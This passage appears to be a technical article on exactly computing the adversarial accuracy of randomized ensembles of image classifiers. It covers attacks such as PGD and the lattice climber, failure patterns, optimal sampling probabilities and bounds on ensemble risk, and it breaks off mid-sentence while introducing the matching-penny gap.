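# Exact computation of adversarial accuracy for randomized ensembles with finitely many members

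## Randomized ensembles, adversarial perturbations and the accuracy being measured

A randomized ensemble is a finite set of classifiers from which a system draws one at random to answer each query. Researchers proposed it as a defence against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes an attacker makes to an input so that a classifier gets it wrong. Such a defence is usually measured by its adversarial accuracy, the expected share of inputs it still classifies correctly when the attacker makes the worst possible change to each one. For a randomized ensemble, part of the calculation is simple and exact. The rest depends on a search that may fail, and the main dispute about these ensembles has been over that search.

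### Perturbations and budgets

A classifier maps an input, typically an image stored as a list of numbers, to one of a fixed set of labels. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a picture of a panda that a neural network labels correctly. There can be a second picture that looks identical to a human but that the same network labels incorrectly. The difference between the two pictures is the adversarial perturbation.

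Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the first account of adversarial perturbations in deep networks. They looked for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image, and found a barely visible one for every sample and network they tested. Random noise does far less damage. Handwritten digits with so much noise that a person could hardly read them were still classified correctly about half the time, while crafted changes a small fraction of that size left none classified correctly. An average over random changes is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the worst change, which has to be searched for.

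They also found that perturbations carry over from one network to another, which matters for ensembles. Perturbations crafted against one digit classifier also fooled others with different architectures or settings, but the second classifier's error rate on the perturbed digits ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Some perturbations even fooled networks trained on entirely separate data.

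*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may shift each pixel by more than half its range can turn every image into the same grey rectangle, which leaves a classifier no way to tell them apart. Evaluations therefore fix a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. A common choice for small colour images is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which lets the attacker move each colour value, on its scale of 0 to 255, up or down by at most 8 steps, independently of the others. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker is choosing a point in a box of 3,072 dimensions. Other evaluations bound the Euclidean length of the change instead.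 Both norms are convenient approximations of what a person would not notice, and an accuracy under attack can be interpreted only if the norm and the budget are reported with it.

### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into a single optimization problem. A network's loss is high when the network gives the correct label little probability. Adversarial training chooses the network's parameters to make the average loss small when each input has the worst perturbation within the budget, whereas ordinary training uses unperturbed inputs. In practice, each step of adversarial training attacks the current network and then trains it on the perturbed inputs with their correct labels.

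The attack they used for this, projected gradient descent or PGD, has been the workhorse of the field since. It starts from a random perturbation inside the budget, computes how the loss would change if each input value moved slightly, takes a step that raises the loss, and returns to the allowed region if the step has left it. In the maximum norm one step is

$$\delta^{(k)} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\delta^{(k-1)} + s\,\mathrm{sgn}(g),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\right)$$

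where $\delta^{(k)}$ is the perturbation after $k$ steps, $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the input as perturbed so far, and $s$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each coordinate of the gradient. The clipping cuts every coordinate back to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

These steps are not guaranteed to reach the worst perturbation, because the loss has many local maxima and PGD can stop at any of them. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The maxima it found were far apart but had very similar loss values, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher ones. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist.

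Their own results show how much the measured accuracy depends on the attack. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a perturbation budget of 8 in the maximum norm, classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. Each of these last three figures is a measured adversarial accuracy, the accuracy on the perturbations that a particular attack found. A perturbation that fools the network proves an error, but an attack can fail to find one that exists, so the true adversarial accuracy on those images is at most 45.8%.

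*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how large the gap can get by re-examining nine defences from a single conference. Seven appeared robust because their gradients were useless to the attacker, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences without this flaw. However, *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) notes that adversarial training uses known attacks, so an attack not used in training may still succeed.

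### Drawing one member instead of running them all

Adversarial training somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and still leaves many images open to attack, so combining several networks was a natural thing to try. An ensemble has members $f_1$ to $f_M$. A deterministic ensemble runs all of them on every input, adds up their scores for each label and returns the label with the highest total, so the same input always gets the same answer. A randomized ensemble has a fixed sampling probability for each member, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_M$, which sum to one. For each query, it draws one member with these probabilities, runs only that member and returns its label.

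A randomized ensemble of $M$ members does $1/M$ of the computation of a deterministic one. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, compared the two designs using four copies of ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network. The deterministic ensemble needed 4.4 billion arithmetic operations per query, while the randomized one needed 1.1 billion, the same as a single network. The randomized ensemble saves no memory, because any member might be drawn and so all of them must stay loaded.

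Majority voting and random selection also handle disagreement between members differently. Suppose that a perturbation fools one of three members. A majority vote is still always right, while a member drawn uniformly at random is right two times in three. If the perturbation fools two of the three, the vote is always wrong and the random draw is right one time in three. Whether randomizing helps therefore depends on how often an attacker can fool two members with the same perturbation.

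The hope that a random draw would help comes from games in which a predictable player loses. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If a player always chooses rock, an opponent who knows this can play paper and win every round. A player who picks each move with equal probability loses only a third of the rounds, whatever the opponent does. The paper also gives a condition for randomization to help: several equally good solutions exist, and no single input is bad for all of them. This condition is demanding for classifiers, because it rules out exactly the kind of perturbation that carried over from one network to another in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments.

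Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) gave randomized ensembles their theoretical footing in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They described attack and defence as a game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses a perturbation for every input, with a small penalty for perturbing. They proved that no pair of fixed choices is stable, because once the defender adapts to the best attack on the current classifier, a different attack becomes the best one. They also proved that randomizing can improve on any single classifier $h_1$. Let $h_2$ be the best classifier against the best attack on $h_1$. A random draw between the two that favours $h_1$ heavily enough has a strictly lower penalized risk than $h_1$ alone. In their toy example, an attacker can push eight points across the decision boundary. Moving the boundary, as adversarial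 training does, reduces the count to seven. An even draw between two boundaries reduces it to 6.5 on average, since two of the original attacks always work, while the other six and three new ones each work half the time.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers two-class problems and an attacker who is penalized for perturbing, whereas the attacker in standard evaluations faces no penalty as long as the change stays within the budget. It also requires $h_2$ to be an exact best response, which nobody can compute for a deep network, so the training method that Pinot and colleagues built on the idea uses an approximation. Much of the later theory also covers only two classes, a gap that Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) set out to narrow in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*.

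### What the attacker knows, and when

In the usual threat model for randomized ensembles, the attacker knows every member's architecture and weights, can compute any gradient and knows the sampling probabilities, but does not know which member will be drawn. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) state in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that the attacker neither knows nor can manipulate the randomness behind a prediction. Athalye and colleagues had earlier set the same rule for randomized defences in general.

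The rule holds only if the draw is independent of the input, a condition Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) call crucial in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. If a system picked its member by computing a function of the image, an attacker who knew that function could choose a perturbation that also influenced the pick. The model concerns average performance with one perturbation per input. Adversarial accuracy therefore does not measure the easier task of an attacker who can keep submitting until one attempt succeeds.

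Some proposals assume a different attacker. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, also rely on unpredictability, answering each query with a random subset of small classifiers. But their attacker sees only the returned labels, and they measure the defence by how many queries an evasion takes. A defence could take very many queries to evade and still have low accuracy against an attacker who has the members' weights.

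The attacker cannot see which member is drawn, so the perturbation must be chosen before the draw. This fixes the order of two operations in the calculation of adversarial accuracy, and reversing them can change the result. Suppose an ensemble has two members, each drawn half the time, and both label the clean input correctly. Within the budget, some perturbations fool the first member and others fool the second, but none fools both.

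| Perturbation | Member 1 | Member 2 | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | right | right | 100% |
| One aimed at member 1 | wrong | right | 50% |
| One aimed at member 2 | right | wrong | 50% |

An attacker who must choose a perturbation before the draw can reduce expected accuracy to 50% at best. An attacker who could see the draw first would use whichever perturbation fools the sampled member, and accuracy would be zero. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call this a matching-pennies configuration, after the game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. If the draw were 90–10 instead, the attacker would target the more likely member and reduce expected accuracy to 10%.

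In symbols, write $\mathbb{1}\{f_i(x+\delta)\neq y\}$ for a quantity that is 1 if member $i$ gets the perturbed input wrong and 0 if it gets it right, where $x$ is the input and $y$ its correct label. Then it is always true that

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f_i(x+\delta)\neq y\}\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{1}\{f_i(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

with $\mathbb{E}_i$ standing for the average over the draw. The left side belongs to the attacker who commits first, and the right side to one who sees the draw. They are equal when a single perturbation fools every member that any perturbation can fool, and on such an input the random draw has gained the defender nothing over showing the attacker which member is in play. The inequality also exposes a tempting mistake. An evaluator who attacks each member separately and averages the resulting accuracies has computed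 the right side, and so may make the ensemble look weaker than it is.

Averaging the left side over inputs gives the adversarial risk:

$$\eta = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f_i(x+\delta)\neq y\}\big]\Big]$$

Adversarial accuracy, which many papers call robust accuracy, is $1-\eta$. With a budget of zero, $\eta$ is the ordinary error rate. The formula for $\eta$ takes an average over members, then a maximum over perturbations, then an average over inputs. Evaluators may compute each of these exactly, estimate it or only bound it, and a published figure often combines these approaches. The average over inputs is exact for the images in a given test set but an estimate for all the images that the set represents. An attack such as PGD gives only a lower bound on the maximum. The average over members is a short weighted sum when there are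 few members, but many other randomized defences add continuous noise and so have no finite list of members to sum over.

Attackers also have to deal with the inner average, because PGD on a randomized classifier needs a gradient that accounts for the randomness. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues used against randomized defences, averages the gradient over the randomness, usually by drawing fresh samples at each step. Pinot and colleagues knew the exact weights of their ensemble's two members, so they computed the expectation directly instead of sampling.

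## Why a finite number of members allows an exact average

For any given perturbation, the only thing left to chance in a randomized ensemble is which member will answer. An evaluator who has all the members can run each of them on the perturbed input, note which ones still return the correct label and add up the sampling probabilities of those members. The total is the expected accuracy at that perturbation:

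$$A(\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\,\mathbb{1}\{f_i(x+\delta)=y\}$$

Suppose an ensemble has three members with sampling probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and a perturbation fools only member 2. The expected accuracy is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. A single query gets either a right or a wrong answer, but the chance of a right one is exactly 0.65.

### The cost of scoring a perturbation

The sum takes $M$ forward passes, one for each member. It uses only the labels that the members return, so it works for any architecture and needs no gradients. Each member must be deterministic, and the evaluator must be able to run the members separately. An evaluator who can only query the deployed system sees one randomly chosen label per query and has to estimate the accuracy from repeated queries.

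Scoring an ensemble costs $M$ times as much as querying it, but that is still very little next to the cost of the attack. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Lattice Climber Attack*, compared three attacks on ensembles of three to eight members:

- expected-loss PGD, which is PGD applied to the members' loss averaged with the sampling probabilities;
- ARC, which tries to fool the members one after another with a single perturbation;
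- their own lattice climber attack, which builds up a group of members that one perturbation can fool together.

For five members, their settings allowed up to 2,500 gradient computations per image in each run of expected-loss PGD, 4,000 for ARC and 750 for the lattice climber. Scoring the resulting perturbation takes five forward passes. ARC, which Dbouk and Shanbhag introduced in 2022, uses exact scoring within the attack. It computes the expected accuracy after each candidate change to the perturbation and rejects the change if accuracy has gone up.

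The same method covers defences that draw several classifiers at once, as long as the possible draws are few enough to list. For the random subsets that Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues use, the sum runs over subsets instead of single members. Suppose such a system has ten classifiers for a two-class problem, draws three of them uniformly and takes a majority vote. If a perturbation fools four of the ten classifiers, 40 of the 120 possible subsets contain at least two fooled classifiers and vote wrongly, so the expected accuracy is exactly two thirds. Ten forward passes are enough to compute this, because the ten labels determine every subset's vote.

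### What the claims of exactness cover

Pinot and colleagues described their 2020 results as the "exact expected accuracy" of their ensemble. In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag wrote that a finite set of members permits "exact computation of expectations" without Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates the average from random draws. Both statements are correct. However, Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper overstates what they calculated when it says they could "compute the adversarial risk (or accuracy) *exactly*".

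They computed two of the three operations in adversarial risk exactly: the average over members and, for the test images, the average over inputs. They did not compute the third, the maximum over perturbations, exactly, because the perturbations came from ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag had proved only a limited guarantee for ARC, even for linear two-class members. If every member labels the clean input correctly and some allowed perturbation lowers the expected accuracy, ARC will find one that lowers it, but not necessarily the one that lowers it most. They proved no guarantee for deep networks. The 2023 paper acknowledges elsewhere that a perfect attack "may not always exist".

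Later attacks on the same networks show how much the choice of attack matters. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues attacked the five-member ensemble that Dbouk and Shanbhag had released with the 2023 paper, using a budget of 0.03 in the maximum norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Its measured accuracy was 49.9% under ARC and 46.1% under the lattice climber. The gap was far wider for three-member ensembles from DVERGE, a training method that tries to give members different weaknesses. Averaged over three training runs, their accuracy was 39.2% under expected-loss PGD, 5.8% under ARC and 1.9% under the lattice climber. All these figures use an exact average over members, but an attack can miss the worst perturbation and so overestimate adversarial accuracy. For the DVERGE ensembles, the 39.2% figure was too high by at least 37 points.

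### Failure patterns

A failure pattern is a list of zeros and ones, one per member, with a 1 for each member that a given perturbation fools. With three members, 010 means that the perturbation fools only member 2. Perturbations with the same pattern give the same expected accuracy, so the worst case depends only on which patterns the attacker can produce. An ensemble with $M$ members has at most $2^M$ patterns, or eight for three members, even though the attacker chooses a point in thousands of dimensions.

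Dbouk and Shanbhag used this in 2023 to rewrite the maximum. Let $\mathcal{U}(x)$ be the set of patterns that some perturbation within the budget can produce at input $x$. These are the reachable patterns. The risk at that input is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\,\mathbb{1}\{f_i(x+\delta)\neq y\}\;=\;\max_{u\in\mathcal{U}(x)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}u_i\,\alpha_i$$

The attacker picks the reachable pattern whose failing members have the largest total probability. This requires no assumptions about the classifiers, so it holds for deep networks as well as linear classifiers.

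Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, had made much the same observation from the attacker's side. They grouped perturbations by the exact labels that the classifiers return, which gives $k^n$ groups for $n$ classifiers and $k$ classes, and noted that the expected loss is constant within each group. Three classifiers and ten classes give 1,000 groups, but adversarial accuracy depends only on whether each label is right or wrong, so the groups reduce to eight patterns. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) contains a related count for an attacker who randomizes over attacks on a whole data set. There, the result depends only on how many inputs each classifier gets wrong, so with $|X|$ inputs and $|C|$ classifiers the attacker never needs more than $(|X|+1)^{|C|}$ different attacks.

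Even when the list of possible patterns is short, an evaluator still has to find out which ones an allowed perturbation can produce. The perturbations that fool members 1 and 3 together may occupy a tiny part of the allowed region, which an attack can easily miss. The problem is easier when the members are linear, because the perturbations that give a particular set of labels then form a convex region, and an evaluator can check each region by convex optimization. Perdomo and Singer showed that this finds the worst perturbation in polynomial time when the number of linear members is fixed, and that the problem becomes NP-hard when the number of members can grow with the number of input dimensions. For deep networks, the regions are not convex even with only two members, so evaluators either rely on attacks or use verification, which proves what any allowed perturbation can do.

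### Two exact averages for the same input

To see how the two calculations differ, suppose the input is a single number, which the attacker may raise or lower by at most 1. The ensemble has three members with sampling probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and all of them label the original number correctly. Member 1 fails if the number rises by more than 0.6, member 2 if it falls by more than 0.5, and member 3 if it falls by more than 0.8.

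| Change to the input | Failure pattern | Members still right | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or too small to matter | 000 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1.00 |
| Rise of more than 0.6 | 100 | 2 and 3 | 0.60 |
| Fall of between 0.5 and 0.8 | 010 | 1 and 3 | 0.65 |
| Fall of more than 0.8 | 011 | 1 | 0.40 |

The other four patterns are unreachable. An attack cannot both raise and lower the number, so none fools member 1 together with another member, and member 3 fails only when member 2 also fails. The true adversarial accuracy at this input is therefore 0.40. An evaluator whose attack finds only pattern 100 will report 0.60. Both figures are exact averages over the members, so more precise averaging would not reveal the difference.

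The lattice climber attack can make this mistake. The version that Gnecco Heredia and colleagues designed for two-class linear members considers the members in decreasing order of probability. Here it would start with member 1 and find a perturbation that fools it. It would then find no perturbation that fools members 1 and 2 together, so it would drop member 2. It would drop member 3 for the same reason and stop at pattern 100. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that the attack always reaches a maximal group, meaning a group of fooled members to which no other member can be added. Member 1 alone is such a group, but so are members 2 and 3 together, and their total probability is 0.60 instead of 0.40. The researchers accepted this limitation because they had also proved that finding the best group is NP-hard.

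### How the risk depends on the sampling probabilities

In the example, an attacker never has a reason to choose 010, because 011 fools the same member and one more. That leaves 100 and 011, so the risk is the larger of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2+\alpha_3$. Since the probabilities sum to one, this is the larger of $\alpha_1$ and $1-\alpha_1$, which is smallest when $\alpha_1 = 0.5$. Raising $\alpha_1$ from 0.40 to 0.50 would reduce the risk at this input from 0.60 to 0.50. Raising it further would increase the risk, because the attacker would switch to 100.

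Proposition 1 of Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper extends this to any ensemble and any distribution of inputs. Each pattern contributes a risk that is linear in the sampling probabilities. The maximum of several linear functions is convex and piecewise linear, which means that it consists of flat pieces and never bulges upwards. Averaging over inputs preserves both properties. If $p_k$ is the share of inputs whose set of reachable patterns is $\mathcal{U}_k$, the adversarial risk is

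$$\eta(\alpha)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\max_{u\in\mathcal{U}_k}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}u_i\,\alpha_i$$

With two members there are only five kinds of input. Imagine a test set in which an attacker can fool both members at once on 40% of the inputs, either one but not both on 20%, only member 1 on 5%, only member 2 on 10% and neither on 25%. The formula becomes

$$\eta = 0.40 + 0.20\max(\alpha_1,\alpha_2) + 0.05\,\alpha_1 + 0.10\,\alpha_2$$

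Always using member 1 gives a risk of 0.65, always using member 2 gives 0.70, and choosing between them with equal probability gives 0.575. The risk changes linearly between these three points, so choosing member 1 with probability 0.9 gives 0.635. All of the benefit of randomizing comes from the 20% of inputs on which the attacker must choose which member to fool.

Convexity helps a defender choose the sampling probabilities, because a setting that no small adjustment improves is the best setting overall. It also suggests a way to find that setting. Dbouk and Shanbhag attack the ensemble, record each member's error rate on the perturbed inputs, shift probability away from the members with the highest error rates, and attack again. They proved that this procedure converges to the lowest possible risk on the training images if the attack always finds the worst perturbation.

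An incomplete search can lead to a bad choice of sampling probabilities as well as an inflated accuracy, even when the average over members is exact. In the three-member example, an evaluator who knew only of pattern 100 would take the risk to be $\alpha_1$. Setting $\alpha_1$ to zero would then appear to eliminate the risk, but pattern 011 would fool the resulting ensemble every time.

### What sampling would cost instead

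How much does the exact sum gain over simply drawing members at random? For the headline accuracy, the answer is surprisingly little. Suppose that an evaluator has already fixed one perturbation for each of 10,000 test images, then draws one member per image and counts the correct answers. If the exact expected accuracy on image $j$ is $a_j$, a single draw has variance $a_j(1-a_j)$, which is never more than 1/4. The standard error of the mean over $n$ images is

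$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j(1-a_j)}\ \le\ \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

If one member is drawn at random for each of 10,000 images, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is at most 0.5 percentage points. Images on which the members all succeed or all fail do not contribute to it. With two members chosen with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the maximum falls to 0.3 points, and drawing a hundred times per image would divide it by ten. The choice of attack changed the DVERGE ensembles' accuracy by 37 points, so sampling noise would have been small in comparison.

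For a single image, sampling is much less reliable. Probabilities near 0.9 and 0.1 are realistic, because Dbouk and Shanbhag repeatedly got them in 2022 when they tuned two-member ensembles trained with Pinot and colleagues' method. Suppose a perturbation fools only the less likely member of such an ensemble. Two forward passes are enough to compute that the exact accuracy falls from 1.00 to 0.90. Ten random draws would all pick the other member with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, and the perturbation would then appear to have had no effect. Getting that probability below 1% takes 44 draws.

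An attack makes such comparisons repeatedly, because it works by choosing the better of two perturbations. In the three-member example, it would need to prefer pattern 011, with an accuracy of 0.40, to pattern 100, with an accuracy of 0.60. If it scored each pattern with ten independent draws, it would rank them wrongly about 13% of the time and tie them another 12%. Gradients have the same problem. An attack that samples one member per step from a 90–10 ensemble gets no information about the less likely member in nine steps out of ten. Too small a sample can bias the attack, as Pinot and colleagues warned. An attack that keeps the best of many noisy scores also tends to select lucky ones, which further distorts sampled evaluations.

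An attack can still be weak even if it computes the expected loss exactly. The expected accuracy changes only in jumps, when a member switches from right to wrong, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the attack. Gradient attacks therefore use a smooth substitute, such as the cross-entropy loss. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that the perturbation that maximizes the average of the substitute may not be the one that causes the most errors.

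With exact scoring, as with a single network, the measured accuracy on the test images can be too high but never too low. A sampled score can fall below the true accuracy after an unlucky run of draws. Exact scores also let an evaluator combine attacks safely by keeping, for each image, the perturbation with the lowest accuracy. The result is still an upper limit on the true accuracy, at least as tight as the limit from any single attack.

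### Why continuous noise has no such sum

Pinot and colleagues observed that a defence that adds random noise to its input amounts to an infinite mixture, because each possible noise vector turns the network into a slightly different classifier. The sum over members then becomes an integral over noise vectors $z$ with probability density $q$:

$$A(\delta)=\int \mathbb{1}\{f(x+\delta+z)=y\}\,q(z)\,dz$$

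For a small colour image, the integral has 3,072 dimensions, and no usable formula describes the region where a deep network gives the right label. The set of noise values a computer can generate is finite but far too large to enumerate. A defence that switches 40 image transformations on or off independently also has too many possible outcomes to enumerate, about a trillion.

A finite set of networks does not allow an exact average if each network also receives random noise. *CEAR* (2026) describes a method for certifying ensembles that adds noise to the input of every network and looks for the label the ensemble is most likely to return. Computing this label exactly is infeasible, so the method estimates it by Monte Carlo sampling. Its guarantees therefore hold with high probability rather than with certainty, and it gives no answer when the samples are inconclusive.

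An evaluator could get an exact sum by generating, for example, ten noise vectors and reusing them for every query, but this would evaluate a different defence. The network combined with each vector would be a deterministic member with a sampling probability of 0.1, so everything in this section would apply. However, the attacker would know all ten vectors and could tailor a perturbation to them, which is impossible when the noise is fresh. The perturbation that works best against fresh noise works equally well against ten frozen vectors, averaged over all the ways of choosing them, and an ideal attacker would replace it only with one that works better. The frozen version's true adversarial accuracy is therefore, on average, no higher than the original's and may be much lower, so its exact score is not an exact score for the defence that someone intends to deploy.

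## What can be proved about an ensemble's accuracy

Exact scoring does not rule out a better attack, but some limits on a finite ensemble's accuracy hold whatever the attack. Several of these limits require only an estimate of each member's individual robustness. In small cases, a solver can replace the attack.

### The two-member case

A member is vulnerable at an input if some perturbation within the budget makes it misclassify. In 2023 Dbouk and Shanbhag completely solved the case of two members, using the five kinds of input possible in that case.

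| What an attacker can do at the input | Share of inputs | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fool either member, but not both at once | $p_{\text{either}}$ | $p_{\text{either}}\max(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)$ |
| Fool both with one perturbation | $p_{\text{both}}$ | $p_{\text{both}}$ |
| Fool only member 1 | $p_{\text{only 1}}$ | $p_{\text{only 1}}\,\alpha_1$ |
| Fool only member 2 | $p_{\text{only 2}}$ | $p_{\text{only 2}}\,\alpha_2$ |
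| Fool neither | the rest | 0 |

The adversarial risk $\eta$ is the sum of the last column. Member 1's own risk, $\eta_1$, is $p_{\text{either}}+p_{\text{both}}+p_{\text{only 1}}$, and $\eta_2$ has the same form, so $\eta_1-\eta_2$ equals $p_{\text{only 1}}-p_{\text{only 2}}$. Now raise $\alpha_1$ gradually from 0 to 1. Below one half, the risk changes at the constant rate $-p_{\text{either}}+\eta_1-\eta_2$. Above one half, the rate is $p_{\text{either}}+\eta_1-\eta_2$. The risk therefore falls until $\alpha_1=1/2$ and rises afterwards exactly when

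$$p_{\text{either}} > |\eta_1-\eta_2|$$

Under this condition an even draw is the only best choice, and its risk is

$$\eta=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\eta_1+\eta_2-p_{\text{either}}\right)$$

If the condition fails, using one member alone is at least as good as any mixture.

If two members each have a risk of 0.5, and on 20% of inputs an attacker can fool either one but not both at once, an even draw between them has a risk of (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4. Randomizing therefore raises adversarial accuracy from 50% to 60%. If the risks are 0.45 and 0.60, the same 20% share still helps because it exceeds the 0.15 difference between them, but the risk falls only from 0.45 to 0.425. If the share were 10%, the defender would do better to discard the weaker member.

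With two members, the true risk is linear in $\alpha_1$, the probability of drawing the better member, between $\alpha_1=0.5$ and $\alpha_1=1$. No intermediate probability can therefore beat both an even draw and always using the better member. This casts suspicion on the 90–10 split in Pinot and colleagues' work, which they found by trying a range of probabilities. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that it cannot be a unique optimum. If an evaluation on fixed inputs shows higher accuracy at 0.9 than at both 0.5 and 1, its attack must have missed perturbations at 0.9.

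$p_{\text{either}}$ is hard to measure. If an attack misses a joint perturbation, the input is counted in the "either" row instead of the "both" row, which makes randomizing look better than it is. Dbouk and Shanbhag also expect $p_{\text{either}}$ to be small in practice compared with the members' risks, because perturbations transfer between networks.

For three members, there is a proof that at least one of ten candidate sets of probabilities is always optimal: any single member, an even draw between any two, an even draw among all three, or one member with probability 1/2 and the others with 1/4 each. Sometimes the last kind has a lower risk than all the others. Suppose that on half the inputs an attacker can fool either member 1 alone or members 2 and 3 together. On the other half, the attacker can fool member 2 or member 3, but not both, and can never fool member 1. Probabilities of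 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 then give a risk of 0.375, while no other candidate gets below 0.5.

With more members, the list of candidates becomes too long, so Dbouk and Shanbhag use the iterative procedure of attacking and reweighting. Their convergence guarantee is weak at any practical number of rounds, because the error bound shrinks only logarithmically with the number of rounds. For four members, starting from equal probabilities, 1,000 rounds with the most favourable step size guarantee a risk within about 0.30 of the optimum. The procedure may do far better than this bound.

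### Limits from the members' own risks

How much could randomizing help if an evaluator knew nothing except each member's risk? Sort the risks so that $\eta_1$ is the smallest and $\eta_M$ the largest. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for any sampling probabilities,

$$\min_{k}\ \frac{\eta_k}{k}\ \le\ \eta(\alpha)\ \le\ \eta_M$$

The ensemble's adversarial risk is at least $c$, the smallest of the ratios $\eta_k/k$. For any $t$ between 0 and 1, let $n(t)$ be the number of members whose sampling probability exceeds $t$. Wherever at least one of these members is vulnerable, the attacker can cause an error with probability above $t$ by attacking that member. The share of such inputs is at least the largest individual risk among the $n(t)$ members, which is at least $\eta_{n(t)}$ and therefore at least $c\,n(t)$. The ensemble's risk is the integral over $t$ of the share of inputs with an error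 probability above $t$, so it is at least $c\int n(t)\,dt$. Since $\int n(t)\,dt$ is the sum of the sampling probabilities, which is 1, the risk is at least $c$.

For members with risks of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.90, the ratios are 0.50, 0.27 and 0.30, so no randomized ensemble of these three can have a risk below 0.27, or an adversarial accuracy above 73%. If 0.27 is attainable, choosing between the two strongest members with equal probability attains it, and the third member doesn't help. The ratios also suggest how weak a new member can be before it stops improving the limit. A second member may have at most twice the risk of the first, a third at most 1.5 times the risk of the second, and a fourth at most 4/3 that of the third. Only the condition on the second member is strictly necessary for randomizing to help. Tightening either bound requires further information, although Dbouk and Shanbhag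 acknowledge a "decent gap" between the theoretical limits and the robustness they achieved.

The upper bound is a modest guarantee that deterministic ensembles lack. Suppose an attacker can make member 1 wrong on one of two inputs and member 2 wrong on the other, each time so confidently that the wrong scores outweigh the other member's correct ones. Each member has a risk of 0.5. The deterministic ensemble, which adds up the scores, is wrong on both inputs and has a risk of 1, while drawing one member at random gives a risk of 0.5. This is a worst case, and deterministic ensembles are not necessarily more vulnerable in general.

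### Why the lower bound survives imperfect attacks

For deep networks, an evaluator has only the error rates that attacks produced, which may be lower than the true risks $\eta_k$ but never higher. The lower bound computed from these rates is still valid on the same test inputs, though it may be looser, because lowering some of the risks cannot raise the ratios $\eta_k/k$, even after the risks are sorted again. The upper bound may fail, because the worst member's true risk may be higher than its measured risk.

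This bound is useful because it only requires attacking one deterministic network at a time, which is much better understood than attacking a random draw among several. An evaluator who keeps the result for each image can also tighten the bound by finding, for each image, the highest sampling probability among the members that the single-network attacks fooled, and then averaging these probabilities over the images. The true risk is at least as large as this average.

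If an attacker can always fool member 2 of a two-member ensemble, then $\eta_2=1$ and the lower bound becomes the smaller of $\eta_1$ and 1/2. The ensemble's adversarial accuracy is therefore at most 50% or member 1's own adversarial accuracy, whichever is larger.

This ceiling also follows without the general theorem. If the system draws member 2 at least half the time, the attacker fools member 2 on every input and accuracy is at most 50%. Otherwise the attacker fools member 1 wherever possible and member 2 everywhere else. If $a_1$ is member 1's adversarial accuracy, the ensemble's accuracy is then at most

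$$\alpha_1 a_1+\alpha_2(1-a_1)$$

which lies between $a_1$ and 50%. For a given split this is often much lower than the general ceiling. With $a_1=0.45$ and a 90–10 draw, it is 46%. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, Pinot and colleagues' training method produces just this kind of pair, with one somewhat robust member and one that has no robustness at all.

Adding more non-robust members raises the upper bound on the ensemble's adversarial accuracy slowly. If one member is robust and an attacker can always fool the other $M-1$, the ensemble's accuracy cannot exceed the larger of $1-1/M$ and the robust member's own adversarial accuracy, $a_1$. If $a_1$ is 70%, the ensemble needs at least four members before randomizing can improve on using the robust member alone.

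### The matching-penny gap

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues put the benefit of randomizing into a single quantity in 2023, and their version also covers infinitely many members. At a given input, add up the sampling probabilities of all vulnerable members. Then find the largest total probability of members that one perturbation can fool together. The difference between the two totals is the matching-penny gap, written $\pi(x,y)$. For a finite ensemble their theorem is

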